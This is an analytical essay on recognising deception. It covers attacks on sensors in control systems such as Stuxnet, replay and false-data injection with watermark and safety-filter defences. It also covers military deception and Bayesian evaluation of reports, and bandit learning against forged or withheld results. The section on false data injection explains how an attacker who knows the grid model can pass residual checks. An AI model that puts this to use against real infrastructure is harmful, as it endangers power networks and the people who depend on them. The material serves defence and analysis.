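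*State Reconstruction Under Malicious Sensor Attacks* (2025) claims it can recover the exact state "under proper conditions" even when more than half the sensors are false. This is possible against a careless opponent. If three of five thermometers show three different false temperatures, the two that agree are probably right. But if the opponent sets all three to the same temperature, the agent can't distinguish this from two false thermometers and three true ones. The "proper conditions" must therefore exclude some coordinated attacks, the kind a capable opponent would choose. The survey *Sparsity in control problems* (2026) still describes recovery as impossible when more than half the sensors are under attack.

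### Why the guarantee can be weaker than it looks

Fawzi and colleagues prove that for almost all linear systems, the agent can correct the errors as long as fewer than half of its sensors are false. "Almost all" here means roughly that the result would hold for a system with randomly chosen numbers. Engineers don't choose those numbers at random, and the result fails for one of the paper's own examples.

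The example is a model of a power network with 35 sensors, of which 34 measure power and one measures the rotor angle of a generator. Power flows depend on the differences between angles, so if every angle shifts by the same amount, only the angle sensor's reading changes. An opponent who controls that sensor can shift its reading, and no one can detect or correct the change. The number of false sensors that can always be corrected is therefore zero, not 17. Fawzi and colleagues recognised the problem and excluded this sensor from their simulated attacks.

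With that sensor safe, their method recovered the state in every simulation when up to four others were false, and in more than 90% when up to twelve were. But they chose the false sensors at random. An opponent who knew the network would look for states whose readings differ on only a few meters.

Identifying the false sensors can also take too long. The most reliable method looks for the smallest set of false sensors that would explain the readings. With 35 sensors, there are about 4.5 billion possible sets of 17. Fawzi and colleagues used a faster method that minimises the total size of the discrepancies instead of the number of false sensors. On a random system with 20 sensors, it always succeeded when up to five were false, compared with a theoretical limit of nine.

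The condition also assumes that the sensors have no noise, nothing disturbs the system, and the agent knows A and C exactly. Fawzi and colleagues left noise as an open question. According to *Runtime Assurance Under Measurement Attack* (2026), Pajic and colleagues later extended the guarantee to systems with noise and modelling errors.

When sensors are noisy, the agent can usually only limit its error. Suppose three true thermometers read 19.8, 20.1 and 20.3 °C, and an opponent sets two others to 90 °C. The average of the five is 48 °C, but the median is 20.3 °C. As long as fewer than half the thermometers are false, the median stays within the range of the true readings. The opponent can still move the median within that range, which is wider when the sensors are noisier.

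### False data that pass a residual test

Engineers commonly look for faulty sensors by calculating a residual, the gap between the sensors' readings and the readings the agent's model predicts. The agent finds the state that best fits the readings, works out what the sensors should show in that state, and raises an alarm if the gap exceeds a threshold.

For readings of 5, 5 and 8, the best fit is 4.33 for each load, which predicts 8.67 for their sum. Each meter is then off by 0.67. If the meters are normally accurate to within 0.1, this is clearly a fault.

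The threshold has to allow for normal noise. *Peak Bounds for the Estimation Error under Sensor Attacks* (2026) notes that catching every fault and attack often conflicts with avoiding false alarms. A test that runs once a minute with a 5% false alarm rate will produce about 72 false alarms a day. Raising the threshold reduces false alarms but lets larger errors through.

An opponent who controls two of the three meters can escape detection even when the threshold is strict. For example, he can change the true readings of 3, 5 and 8 to 5, 5 and 10. These readings are consistent, so the residual is zero and the agent estimates x as 5.

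Liu, Ning and Reiter (2011), in *False Data Injection Attacks against State Estimation in Electric Power Grids*, generalised this trick, which they first published in 2009. They write the readings as

z = Hx + e,

where x is the state, H converts it into readings, and e is noise. If x̂ is the agent's estimate, the residual is z − Hx̂. Now suppose the opponent picks any error c and adds Hc to the readings. The agent's estimate becomes x̂ + c, and the new residual is

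(z + Hc) − H(x̂ + c) = z − Hx̂.

The attack leaves the residual unchanged, so if the true readings would have passed the test, the false ones pass too. Better meters and a lower threshold would not prevent this. In the example, c adds 2 to x and nothing to y, so Hc adds 2, 0 and 2 to the three readings.

The opponent must know H, which depends on how the network's lines connect and on their electrical properties. Maintenance and breakdowns change H often, and normally only the control centre has the current version. The opponent must also be able to alter enough meters, or their data on the way to the control centre. If there are m meters and n unknown quantities, any m − n + 1 meters are enough. In the example, that means any two.

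In large networks, an attacker may need far fewer meters, because each quantity affects only a few nearby ones. Liu and colleagues simulated a network with 300 nodes and 1,122 meters, where the attacker usually needed to control only ten meters to put a chosen error into one quantity. Their simulations used a simplified linear model of power flow, which is less accurate for large networks, and they acknowledge that experienced operators might notice something odd.

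A defender can rule out these attacks by protecting enough meters to determine the state from those meters alone. In the example, any two are enough. The 300-node network has about one unknown quantity per node, so the defender would need to protect about 300 carefully chosen meters, while an attacker might need to corrupt only ten. A defender who can't protect that many should start with the meters that reveal the most dangerous errors.

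### Stuxnet and replayed readings

An opponent can avoid having to know the model by replaying old readings, which agree with one another because they are real.

Stuxnet, a malicious program discovered in 2010, used such a replay at Natanz, Iran's uranium enrichment plant. *To Kill a Centrifuge* (Langner, 2013) analyses what Stuxnet's creators were trying to do. The program contained two attacks on the centrifuges that enriched the uranium (*More on Stuxnet*, Schneier on Security, 2013). The first was more complex and stealthy. The second, which came years later, was simpler and changed the speed of the centrifuges' rotors.

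The earlier attack recorded 21 seconds of normal sensor readings and played them back in a loop while it raised the pressure in the centrifuges. The plant's own control program kept running, but it received the recorded readings, as did the control room screens and any automatic alarms.

Langner's team spent three years analysing Stuxnet. The code is good evidence of what the program would do once it was running, but its creators' intentions are less certain. According to MacSurfer's summary, Langner thinks both attacks were "probably" meant to put destructive stress on the rotors.

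The damage is also partly inferred. The Institute for Science and International Security's *Did Stuxnet take out 1000 centrifuges at the Natanz enrichment plant* concludes from inspection data that one section of the plant had a major problem between November 2009 and late January 2010, which directly affected at least eleven cascades (groups of connected centrifuges). But these centrifuges broke often anyway, at a rate of up to 10% a year according to some officials, so the operators could easily have blamed ordinary breakdowns. The timing also fits the later attack better than the earlier one. The 2009 losses are therefore weak evidence of how well the 21-second recording deceived anyone.

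That recording would have repeated about 171 times an hour. Noisy readings almost never repeat exactly, so a program that looked for repeats could have found the loop quickly. An opponent can defeat this check by making a recording as long as the planned attack.

### Checking for a secret signal

Yilin Mo and Bruno Sinopoli proposed a check that also works against long recordings. The agent adds a small random signal to its actions, keeps it secret, and looks for its effects in the observations. Suppose a controller heating a tank tosses a coin every minute to decide whether to set the heater slightly above or below its normal power. Current temperature readings will show the effects of the latest tosses, while a recording will show the effects of old ones.

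*On the invariance of risk-sensitive LQR gain under input randomization* (2026) shows how the agent can measure this. Let e be the secret signal and b its effect on the next reading. The agent includes e in its prediction, calculates the residual r, and multiplies r by e. Normally r is just noise, so the product averages zero. During a replay, the agent predicts a change of b × e that the recording does not contain. The residual then includes −b × e, and the average of r × e is

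−b × s²,

where s² is the variance of the signal.

Suppose each toss changes the reading by a fifth of the noise's standard deviation. After 400 steps of a replay, the average of r × e will typically be about four standard errors from zero, which would rarely happen by chance. With a signal twice as strong, this would take only about 100 steps.

Some controllers can detect a replay without the signal. *Active Detection against Replay Attack*, a survey of this research by Liu, Mo and Johansson, explains that in some systems the gap between the recording and the controller's predictions grows until it sets off an ordinary alarm. In others the gap dies away, and the alarm goes off no more often than usual.

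The signal makes control worse because the agent deliberately departs from the best action it knows. In Mo and Sinopoli's formula, the signal increases a weighted total of squared errors and control effort in proportion to the signal's variance. Doubling the signal's strength catches a replay in a quarter of the time but makes this increase four times as large.

Weerakkody, Ozel and colleagues illustrated the method in *Active Detection for Exposing Intelligent Attacks in Control Systems* with a simulation of four connected water tanks, using a signal that raised this cost by 30%. That is a large increase to accept all the time for protection against an attack that may never come. A designer could reduce it by sending the signal only at unpredictable times, but a replay between signals would go unnoticed for longer.

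The signal doesn't reveal an opponent who adds a false amount to live readings. If he adds 2 °C to every temperature, the readings still rise and fall with the coin tosses. False data of the form Hc also goes undetected, because it is added to the true readings. An opponent who can read the agent's commands and knows its model can also calculate the response to each toss and forge it. A program that only monitors the system can't use the method, because it takes no actions to which it could add a signal.

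Weerakkody and colleagues suggest defending against opponents who know the model by attaching an extra system whose behaviour keeps changing according to a secret random sequence. In their simulation, they added four extra quantities and two extra sensors to the water tanks. An attacker who knew the sequence could change the water levels without being detected, but an attacker who had to guess the sequence was easy to catch. The designer has to build and maintain this extra system, and it only offers protection while the sequence stays secret.

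Weerakkody and colleagues also point out that encryption can't detect physical interference. If someone warms a temperature sensor with a heater, the sensor will send a false reading with a valid signature. The secret signal may not reveal the attack either, because the sensor will still respond to changes in the tank.

Recent work extends the secret signal to systems that are harder to model. *A Nonlinear Incremental Approach for Replay Attack Detection* (2026) shows how to choose the signal for nonlinear systems without redesigning the controller or the detector. *Dynamic Watermarking and Action-Conditioned Latent Dynamics for Secure Vision-Based Controllers* (2026) applies the idea to controllers that steer by camera. An equation for how a steering command changes every pixel is hard to write, so the method uses a learned model that reduces each image to a few numbers.

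### Acting when several explanations remain

An agent doesn't always need to know which sensor is false. When the three meters read 5, 5 and 8, the loads could be 3 and 5, 5 and 3, or 5 and 5. If the only rule is that neither line may carry more than 6, the agent can continue, because all three possibilities are safe. If the total must stay below 9, the agent should reduce the load, because the total could be 10.

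Several papers turn this into a general method. *Computationally Efficient Safe Control of Linear Systems under Severe Sensor Attacks* (2025) works out every state that could explain the readings, given a limit on the number of false sensors. *Secure Safety Filter* (2025) applies the approach to flight control, and *Secure Safety Filter Design for Sampled-data Nonlinear Systems under Sensor Spoofing Attacks* (2025) extends it to nonlinear systems. The filter changes the agent's intended action if needed to keep the system safe.

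The nonlinear version guarantees safety only if the sensors have enough redundancy and some action is safe under every possible explanation of their readings. If one explanation puts a drone just above the ground and another puts it just below a ceiling, either climbing or descending could cause a crash. The agent should therefore start acting cautiously while the explanations still have a safe action in common. The number of combinations to check grows quickly as the designer adds sensors, which makes the method hard to run in real time.

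Some designers instead use a simple monitor that overrides a learned controller when the system gets close to a limit. *Runtime Assurance Under Measurement Attack* considers an opponent who falsifies the measurements this monitor relies on. A small error in the estimate may make ordinary control only slightly worse, but it can stop the monitor from acting. Suppose the monitor cuts the load when the total reaches 9. If the true total is 9.5 and the opponent lowers the reading to 8.9, the monitor does nothing.

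If the opponent can lower the reading by at most 1, the designer can set the monitor to act at 8. If the opponent can lower it by any amount, no margin is large enough. The designer should then protect the meter that reads x + y, since this limit depends only on the total.

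## Recognising a deception built by people

While an engineer can check sensor readings against equations that predict them, an intelligence officer can check reports about an enemy army only against what he expects the enemy to do. A deceiver who learns what the officer expects can send reports that fit it. But the deceiver also depends on feedback, because he has to find out whether his target believes the story.

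### How a deception works

The American researcher Barton Whaley, whose *Stratagem* (1969) covers more than a hundred cases of surprise and deception in war, later described deception as hiding the real and showing the false. An army hides the real when it moves its tanks at night under camouflage, and shows the false when it parks inflatable tanks elsewhere as decoys for the enemy to observe and act on. It usually needs to do both, because an enemy who can see the real tanks is less likely to worry about the inflatable ones.

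*Multidisciplinary Perspectives on Military Deception* (Daniel, Herbig and colleagues, 1980) distinguishes deceptions that leave the target unsure what to believe from those that convince the target of something false. The Allies used the first kind in 1944, when they threatened to land in Scandinavia, Italy, the eastern Mediterranean and several parts of France, and the Germans kept troops in Norway and the Balkans that they needed in France. Germany used the second kind in 1941, when it encouraged Stalin's belief that it would never attack without first issuing an ultimatum, and he was unprepared when Germany attacked.

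Confident error can do more damage than doubt. A defender who spreads twelve divisions equally over four coasts will have three at the coast that is attacked, but he may have none there if he is sure the attack will come elsewhere. Few commanders stake everything on one guess, however, so a deception that aims at confident error often produces only doubt.

Reinforcing a belief is much easier than changing it. American deception planners call this Magruder's principle, after a Confederate general who in 1862 exploited his opponent's fear of being outnumbered. *Strategic Deception and Counterdeception* (Heuer, 1981), by a former CIA officer, uses experiments in psychology to explain the principle. People tend to see what they expect and to explain away whatever doesn't fit. When the British tried to discredit one of their double agents so that the Germans would trust the others more, the Germans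 refused to believe that he was disloyal, however blatantly he behaved.

Sometimes a deceiver must change what the target already believes. In 1943 the Germans correctly expected the Allies to invade Sicily. The British planted a corpse carrying false plans that pointed to Sardinia, and Hitler changed his orders soon after he read the intelligence report. Heuer recommends starting with strong evidence of this kind and quickly following it with supporting evidence, because a target may ignore or forget weak hints that arrive first.

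A deceiver can also create an expectation gradually. Before two German warships passed through the English Channel in February 1942, the Germans slowly increased their jamming of British coastal radar, and the operators grew used to it. Jamming that rises by 5% a day more than quadruples in a month, but an operator who compares each day only with the day before never sees a large change.

The target of a deception may miss the deceiver's signal, receive it in garbled form, misread it or dismiss it. Daniel and colleagues compare a deception to an eight-piece puzzle that the target has to assemble. If each piece independently has a 70% chance of arriving and being understood, all eight succeed only 6% of the time. If the deceiver can see which pieces failed and resend each of them once, the figure rises to 47%. Real deceptions can usually work with a few pieces missing, but this improvement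 shows why a deceiver wants to intercept the target's communications.

The target of a deception can mislead the deceivers by pretending to believe their story. Such false feedback can fool even experienced deceivers. For several years the Germans controlled the Allied agents in Holland and sent false radio messages in their names. The British believed the messages, even though they were doing the same thing with German agents in Britain.

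### Operation Fortitude

Fortitude South was the part of the Allies' 1944 deception plan that concerned the Channel coast. It was meant to convince the Germans that the Normandy landings were only a preliminary to a much larger invasion at the Pas de Calais.

In 1943 the Allies pretended to be about to invade France, but German intelligence thought there were too few troops in Britain for an invasion, and the Germans did not reinforce the coast. The Allies learned from this failure. In 1944 they had 35 to 40 divisions available for a Channel crossing, so they invented enough others to double the apparent total. They simulated troop concentrations in south-east England and supported the story with rumours, bombing and reports from double agents.

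The planners followed the results of their deception in decoded German messages, known as Ultra. Ultra had confirmed that Hitler expected the invasion at the Pas de Calais, so they knew they were reinforcing an existing belief. The decoders had to work quickly, because a message that took a week to decode might describe a belief that Hitler had already given up. John Bevan, who directed British deception, gave Ultra full credit for making it possible to sustain the more complicated stories.

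The Allies expected the Germans to stop believing the story soon after D-Day, once the size of the Normandy force became clear. When evidence mounted that the Germans still expected a second landing, the deceivers kept up the pretence for nearly two months. Powerful German forces stayed near Calais for six weeks after D-Day.

We can't attribute all six weeks to the deception. Calais was the shortest crossing, and Hitler and most of his generals had expected an attack there anyway. They had also spread their forces from Belgium to Cherbourg as a hedge. If, for example, they would have waited three weeks without any false reports, the deception added three. Nobody can observe how long they would have waited, so six weeks is an upper limit on what the deception added.

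The best evidence that the deception directly affected German decisions is the halting of one armoured division. On 9 June the double agent Garbo warned the Germans that Normandy was a diversion. The next day they stopped the 1st SS Panzer Division in Belgium, although they had already ordered it to Normandy. The timing suggests that the warning mattered, but the Germans had other reports supporting the same conclusion, and the order is evidence about only that division.

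Roger Hesketh, who helped carry out Fortitude and wrote its history, warned against claiming too much credit, citing Aesop's fly, which sat on a chariot's axle and took credit for the dust. Daniel and colleagues agree that analysts often exaggerate the importance of deception. They say that a deceiver has to make the target believe something, get him to act on it and benefit from the action, but that people often count a deception as successful when only the belief has changed.

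### Whaley's cases

The most quoted figures on deception come from Whaley's 68 cases of strategic surprise or deception between 1914 and 1968. Heuer reports that deception succeeded in 91% of the cases where someone attempted it, and that 79% of the cases exploited what the target already believed. Every target received some warning, yet surprise or deception still succeeded.

In his introduction to the 2007 reprint, Whaley explains that only six of his cases were already labelled as deception when he found them. About halfway through his research, he began looking closely for deception whenever a source reported surprise, even if the hints were faint. This is a sensible way to find hidden deceptions, but it makes failed ones easy to miss, because a researcher has less reason to look for deception where nobody was surprised.

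Suppose 200 operations used deception and half of them achieved surprise. If a researcher finds 90 of the 100 successes but only 9 of the 100 failures, deception will seem to have worked 91% of the time rather than 50%. The bias in Whaley's sample is unknown, and he included some operations that went badly, such as the Japanese attack on Midway. But the 91% can't be used as the chance that a new deception will succeed.

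The 79% doesn't show that exploiting a belief works better than changing one, either. That would require comparing the success rates of the two kinds of deception. Hindsight may also bias the figure, since anyone who has just been surprised must have expected something else. Magruder's principle is plausible, but the evidence for it comes more from psychology than from this percentage.

Skeffington, in *Military Deception in Focus*, tried to avoid the selection problem by taking a random sample of 40 historical battles. Commanders had used deception in 30–53% of operations, compared with earlier estimates of over 80%. A sample of 40 is small, but if the true rate were 80%, the chance of finding deception in 53% or fewer would be below one in a thousand. The difference could still come partly from how each researcher defined deception. Skeffington's figures also don't measure how often deception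 worked.

Whaley also found ten cases in which an army's detailed plans reached the enemy before an attack. The enemy believed all five sets that were forged and rejected four of the five that were genuine, so it was wrong in nine of the ten cases. Random guessing would probably have done better. Ten cases, chosen because historians had noticed them, can't establish a general rate. But the pattern makes sense, because only a forger takes care to make the loss of the plans look plausible.

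### False bomb damage

An attacker uses photographs taken after an air raid to decide whether to attack again. The defender can falsify this evidence by making a working factory look ruined, or by putting out decoys for the attacker to count as real losses.

In August 1943 British bombers attacked Peenemünde, the research station on the Baltic where the Germans were developing the V-2. The British drew German fighters away from the bombers by making Berlin appear to be the target. Afterwards the Germans made the damage look worse by digging false craters, painting roofs to look charred and leaving damaged buildings unrepaired, while work continued in the surviving buildings. Allied bombers did not return until July 1944.

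It is hard to tell how much of this delay the false damage caused. The Germans moved V-2 production to an underground factory after the raid, and the Allies were busy bombing launch sites in France, so Peenemünde had become a less urgent target. An analyst who suspected a fake could have looked for signs that are harder to hide, such as trains still arriving at a supposedly ruined site.

Yugoslav forces used the other method in Kosovo in 1999, where they set out dummy tanks, guns and bridges during NATO's 78-day bombing campaign. Estimates of their real losses differ widely:

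| Source of the estimate | Tanks | Armoured personnel carriers | Artillery and mortars |
|---|---|---|---|
| US Defense Department, June 1999 | About 120 | About 220 | Up to 450 |
| NATO, September 1999 | 93 | 153 | 389 |
| US Air Force investigation, as reported by Newsweek in May 2000 | 14 | 18 | 20 |

NATO based its September figures on pilots' reports that it had checked against sources such as cockpit video, photographs, witnesses and wreckage. Its investigators had found only 26 destroyed tanks on the ground. NATO argued that the Yugoslavs had removed others before the investigators arrived, and the Defense Department disputed Newsweek's account. The figures also measure different things, because a tank that was hit and later repaired counts as a successful strike but leaves no wreck. The true number of destroyed tanks is probably between the lowest and highest estimates, but the published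 evidence doesn't show where.

Decoys explain only part of the overcount. Pilots claimed hits on 181 tanks, and NATO rejected 88 of these claims, but it attributed only a small share of the rejected claims to decoys. In the other cases, it found no supporting evidence or two pilots had hit the same tank. An air force could estimate its own error beforehand by bombing a mixture of real and dummy tanks on a test range and comparing the assessors' count with the true number.

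### How much three reports are worth

Several reports that agree can be strong evidence or none at all, depending on where they came from. Suppose an analyst puts the chance of an enemy attack in the north at 25%, or odds of 1 to 3, and then receives three reports of troops gathering there. An honest source has an 80% chance of reporting this if the attack is coming in the north and a 20% chance if it isn't, so each honest report favours a northern attack by 4 to 1.

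Bayes' rule multiplies the odds by the strength of the evidence:

new odds = old odds × P(reports if the claim is true) / P(reports if it is false).

| Origin of the three reports | Strength of the evidence | New odds | Probability of an attack in the north |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three independent, honest sources | 4 × 4 × 4 = 64 | 64 to 3 | 96% |
| One honest source, repeated three times | 4 | 4 to 3 | 57% |
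| A deceiver who would send them either way | 1 | 1 to 3 | 25% |

The analyst therefore has to trace each report to whoever first observed the troops, and count three newspapers that copied one traveller as one source. Spies who observed the troops separately are separate sources unless the enemy controls them all, as MI5 controlled the German agents in Britain.

Usually the analyst won't know which row of the table applies. Suppose there is a 20% chance that a deceiver controls all three sources and would send the same reports in any case, and an 80% chance that they are honest and independent. If the attack is coming in the north, the probability of receiving three such reports is

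0.2 + 0.8 × 0.8³ = 0.61,

and if it isn't, the probability is

0.2 + 0.8 × 0.2³ = 0.21.

With a one-in-five chance of deception, the reports favour the claim by only about 3 to 1, so the analyst should lower his estimate of the chance of an attack from 96% to 50%.

More agreement from the same group of sources makes the claim less believable. The probability that it is true drops to 47% with four matching reports and to 32% with ten. An honest source fails to report the troops one time in five, so ten honest sources would rarely all agree, whereas a deceiver can easily arrange for ten reports to match. Clausewitz thought officers were lucky when false reports contradicted each other. In this example, some disagreement would be a reason to trust the sources more.

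A fourth report from a source the deceiver can't control changes the probability much more. If it also favours the claim by 4 to 1, it raises the probability from 50% to 80%.

### Comparing explanations

Heuer's main advice is to list several explanations, some that involve deception and some that don't, and ask how well each piece of evidence distinguishes between them. People tend to treat any evidence that fits what they already believe as support for it, even when it fits the alternatives equally well.

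A German analyst in July 1944 could have set out the evidence like this:

| Evidence | If a second landing was coming | If the second army was mostly invented |
|---|---|---|
| Agents reported large forces in south-east England | Likely | Likely |
| The Allies bombed targets near Calais | Likely | Likely |
| The force in Normandy kept growing | Less likely | Likely |
| Weeks passed without a second landing | Increasingly unlikely | Certain |

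The first two rows are what the Allies would have wanted him to see, so they don't help him choose. The last row is evidence that he could easily overlook, because nothing happened. Suppose he began with an 80% belief in the second landing, and thought that if it was real, it had a 30% chance of coming in any given week. After six weeks without one, the odds fall from 4 to 1 to

4 × 0.7⁶ = 0.47 to 1,

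and his belief should be down to 32%.

People are bad at noticing missing evidence. Heuer describes an experiment in which Fischhoff and colleagues gave experts diagrams of everything that might go wrong with a system, some with parts left out. The experts who got incomplete diagrams failed to notice the gaps, and their judgements suffered. Heuer therefore suggests asking what evidence an enemy plan would produce, how likely anyone is to be able to observe it, and what to conclude if nobody has. A deceiver can prepare for these questions by supplying a reason for the missing evidence. When the British wanted the Germans to expect false invasions in the Mediterranean in 1943, they staged two postponements to explain why no invasion had come.

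Confirming the details of a story often proves little. Daniel and colleagues cite one expert's estimate that a deception should be 80–90% true. If nine of a story's ten details are true, an analyst who checks three at random will miss the false one 70% of the time. He will do even worse if the deceiver has made the false detail the hardest to check, so he should start with the detail that would change his decision.

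Someone who suspects a deception should also look for a channel the deceiver did not expect him to use. A deceiver who invents an army may supply radio messages and dummy tanks but not think to increase local bread deliveries. In the Mediterranean, British deceivers could never be sure of the result because some German agents remained outside their control. The advantage may not last, because a deceiver who learns that bread deliveries are being counted can start sending empty bakery vans.

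Heuer also warns against judging reports only as they arrive. Before the 1973 Arab-Israeli war, American analysts hurriedly compared each day's report with the previous day's. Each report alone may be too weak to change an analyst's mind, even when all of them together should. Reviewing the whole file once a week would help, particularly if the reviewer did not write the earlier assessments.

### Whether these methods help, and what suspicion costs

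Knowing about a bias is not enough to remove it. In an experiment by Alpert and Raiffa that Heuer describes, people kept their estimates too close to their first guess even after feedback showed them the error and the experimenters urged them to correct it. In another, people received false scores for telling real suicide notes from invented ones. They still believed they were good or bad at the task after the experimenters told them the scores were fake. An army that discovers it has trusted a double agent may therefore keep the beliefs he gave it.

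More information may not help analysts recognise a deception either. Heuer reports that it generally made them more confident but not more accurate. He had good reason to recommend comparing explanations, but in 1981 he had no test showing that the method worked against deception.

Later tests of the method have been disappointing. Mandel, Karvetski and Dhami (2018), in *Boosting Intelligence Analysts' Judgment Accuracy*, trained some intelligence analysts to use Heuer's method, analysis of competing hypotheses, and compared them with untrained colleagues. The trained analysts were better at judging which information was useful, but their final probabilities were slightly less accurate. The researchers got much better results by adjusting each analyst's probabilities to add up to 100% and then averaging them across analysts, which cut the average error by about 60%.

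Nobody was trying to deceive the analysts in this test, so it can't show whether the method helps against a deceiver. Averaging might also work less well against one, because analysts who have read the same forged reports are likely to make the same error.

General suspicion can lead an analyst to reject many true reports. Suppose 50 of every 1,000 reports are forged, and his check catches 80% of the forgeries but also rejects 20% of the true reports. He will catch 40 forgeries and reject 190 true reports, nearly five for every forgery caught. If he already believes that half of all reports are forged, he may think his check is working well.

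In November 1977 Egyptian President Anwar Sadat announced that he intended to visit Jerusalem. Israeli military intelligence judged this was most likely a deception to cover preparations for an attack, but the offer was genuine. Heuer suspects that historians overlook many errors of this kind because successful deceptions make better stories. Such errors are also hard for the analyst to correct, because someone who believes there is a deception can explain almost any evidence as part of it.

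Being more alert to deception can strengthen it. An analyst who distrusts all his evidence has to rely more on what he already believed, which helps a deceiver who has reinforced that belief. Heuer warns that the analyst will probably dismiss the reports that contradict that belief, though they may be the true ones.

Abraham Ben-Zvi studied five surprise attacks, including Pearl Harbor and the Arab attack on Israel in 1973. In every case, officials had discounted specific signs of an attack because the signs conflicted with broader assumptions about the enemy. Ben-Zvi concluded that analysts should give such signs more weight. Heuer thinks this may be good advice but points out that Ben-Zvi did not study cases in which officials had correctly ignored alarming signs, so Ben-Zvi couldn't count the false alarms his rule would cause. A deceiver can also provoke false alarms so that the target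 ignores the next warning.

A doubtful report can still be useful if the analyst keeps track of how doubtful it is. According to Heuer, people tend either to reject such reports completely or to accept them and forget their doubts. If an argument depends on three independent reports that are each 80% likely to be true, all three are true only 51% of the time. An analyst who treats each report as certain will badly overestimate the argument's strength.

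Commanders can sometimes act before the analyst has decided between the explanations. A German commander in July 1944 could have kept enough divisions near Calais to delay a second landing there and sent the rest to Normandy. He would have risked a slower response if the second landing was real, but without keeping a whole army waiting for it.

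## Choosing a learning rule when the opponent shapes the results

A commander deciding where to keep his divisions gets few chances to learn from the outcome. Other agents face the same choice thousands of times and can settle on whatever has worked best, so an opponent who shapes the results can influence what they learn. Mathematicians have worked out how much this can worsen an agent's performance.

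Suppose a courier company sends each van by one of two routes and then learns how much of the load arrived. More generally, an agent chooses one of K actions in each of T rounds and sees a payoff between 0 and 1 for that action, but not the payoffs the other actions would have given. This is a bandit problem, named after the slot machine, or "one-armed bandit". The agent's regret is the total payoff of the best single action over all T rounds, minus the agent's own total. If sending every van by the better route would have delivered 7,000 loads and the company delivered 6,800, its regret is 200.

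The best learning rules keep regret on the order of √(KT), ignoring constant factors and sometimes logarithms. For K = 2 routes and T = 10,000 trips, √(KT) is about 141. Because √T grows more slowly than T, the average regret per trip shrinks towards zero, and rules with this property are called no-regret.

The square root arises because small differences are hard to notice. If two routes differ by Δ in average payoff, the company needs about 1/Δ² trips to tell them apart. It loses Δ on each trip on the worse route, so it loses about 1/Δ while learning. If it never notices the difference, it loses at most ΔT. These two losses are equal when Δ is 1/√T, and each is then √T. Over 10,000 trips, the company therefore loses the most when the gap is about 1%. It would notice a larger gap sooner and lose less from a smaller one.

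The missing constants can matter. *Online Bandit Learning against an Adaptive Adversary* (Arora, Dekel and Tewari, 2012) quotes a limit of √(7TK log K) for Exp3, a common rule that chooses at random but favours actions that have worked well. For the two routes, that limit is 312, more than twice 141. Exp3's guarantee holds even if robbers decide which route to ambush each day, as long as the company sees what really arrived.

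### What denial, delay and falsification cost

The theory of partial monitoring covers agents that see only some of their results. *Toward a Classification of Finite Partial-Monitoring Games* (2011) sorted games with two outcomes into four classes, and *Cleaning up the neighborhood* (2018) completed the classification for all finite games. The classes differ in how the agent's regret grows over T rounds. In a trivial game the agent has nothing to learn and its regret is zero. In an easy game it can get information with little loss, and regret grows as √T. In a hard game it must accept larger losses to get information, and regret grows as T^(2/3). In a hopeless game no observation reveals which action is best, and regret grows in proportion to T.

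The courier company would be in a hard game if it could learn about the routes only by sending an inspector in place of a load. After n inspections, it can detect a difference between routes of about 1/√n, so over T trips in total it may still lose up to T/√n on the later ones. The inspections themselves use up n trips. The two losses are equal when n is T^(2/3), or 464 for 10,000 trips.

If the inspectors can't report back either, the game is hopeless. The company can still choose each trip's route by tossing a coin, as the defender of two sites did. If robbers empty every van on one route and none on the other, the company then loses about 5,000 loads instead of possibly all 10,000. An opponent can make a game hopeless by hiding only the observations that distinguish the best action from the others.

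These classes describe only how regret grows with T. *An Information-Theoretic Approach to Minimax Regret in Partial Monitoring* (2019) notes that the known limits for easy games can include arbitrarily large constants, so regret in these games may still be large.

For results that arrive d rounds late, Cesa-Bianchi, Gentile and colleagues (2016), in *Delay and Cooperation in Nonstochastic Bandits*, found that the best possible regret is of order

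√((K + d)T),

ignoring logarithms. With a delay of 100 trips, that is 1,010 for the two routes. A simpler method is to run 101 separate learners in turn, so that each has seen its last result before it chooses again. But the learners don't share what they learn, and regret rises to √((d + 1)KT), or 1,421. With fifty routes the difference is much larger, at 7,106 compared with 1,225. Cesa-Bianchi and colleagues instead use one learner that updates whenever a result arrives, and they limit how far its choices can drift in the meantime. Their result assumes a constant delay and an opponent who fixes all the losses in advance.

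Lykouris, Mirrokni and Paes Leme (2018), in *Stochastic bandits robust to adversarial corruptions*, studied falsified results. One of their examples is click fraud, in which a program repeatedly searches for a term that brings up a rival's advertisement and never clicks on it, so that the advertising platform learns to stop showing it. They measure falsification by C, the sum over all rounds of the largest change the forger makes to any action's payoff in each round.

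Suppose a rule keeps regret to at most R on the reported payoffs. The reports can overstate the agent's total by at most C and understate the best action's total by at most C, so the true regret is at most R + 2C.

Some rules have much lower regret than √(KT) when nobody interferes and each action has a stable average payoff. They try every action, drop the ones that look worse and never return to them. Their regret is of order (log T)/Δ, where Δ is the gap in average payoff between two routes. For a gap of 0.2 and 10,000 trips, that is about 46. But a forger can make such a rule drop the best action for good by falsifying a few early results, and the number he needs grows only as log T.

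Lykouris and colleagues found a rule that keeps most of this speed and resists forgery, but forgery could still add a loss of order KC/Δ or more. *Better Algorithms for Stochastic Bandits with Adversarial Corruptions* (Gupta, Koren and Talwar, 2019) reduced this to order KC. Its rule works in periods of increasing length and never drops an action. It relies only on results from the previous period, so old forgeries stop affecting it. Falsification up to about √(T/K), or 71 for the two routes, does not change the order of the rule's worst-case regret.

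These limits assume that the forger commits to each round's false reports before he sees which action the agent picks. A forger who sees the choice first can do far more damage with the same total change to the results. Suppose route A delivers 70% of each load on average and route B 50%, and the forger reports that nothing arrived whenever the company uses A. A then appears to deliver half a load less than B. If the company's learning rule has a regret of 141 on the reported results, it can use A at most 282 times. The forger changes these results by a total of about 197, and the company loses about 1,944 loads by using B in the remaining rounds. If he had to prepare the reports beforehand, he would need to falsify A's result in every round, for a total of 7,000.

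Wang, Zuo and colleagues (2024), in *Stochastic Bandits Robust to Adversarial Attacks*, showed what an agent can still guarantee against this stronger forger. An agent that knows C can drop an action only when it looks worse by more than noise and forgery together could explain. Its regret is then of order √(KT) + KC, up to logarithms, and no rule can do better. If the agent doesn't know C, their comparable rule has regret of order √(KT) + KC². A designer who can't estimate C should therefore try to keep the agent's choice secret until the result is recorded.

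For K = 2, T = 10,000, d = 100 and C = 2,000, the formulas give:

| Interference | Order of regret | Size |
|---|---|---|
| None | √(KT) | 141 |
| Denial, with information available at a high price | T^(2/3) | 464 |
| Delay of 100 rounds | √((K + d)T) | 1,010 |
| Falsification before the forger sees the choice | √(KT) + KC | 4,141 |
| Denial of all useful information | T | 10,000 |
| Falsification after he sees the choice, C unknown | √(KT) + KC² | No useful limit |

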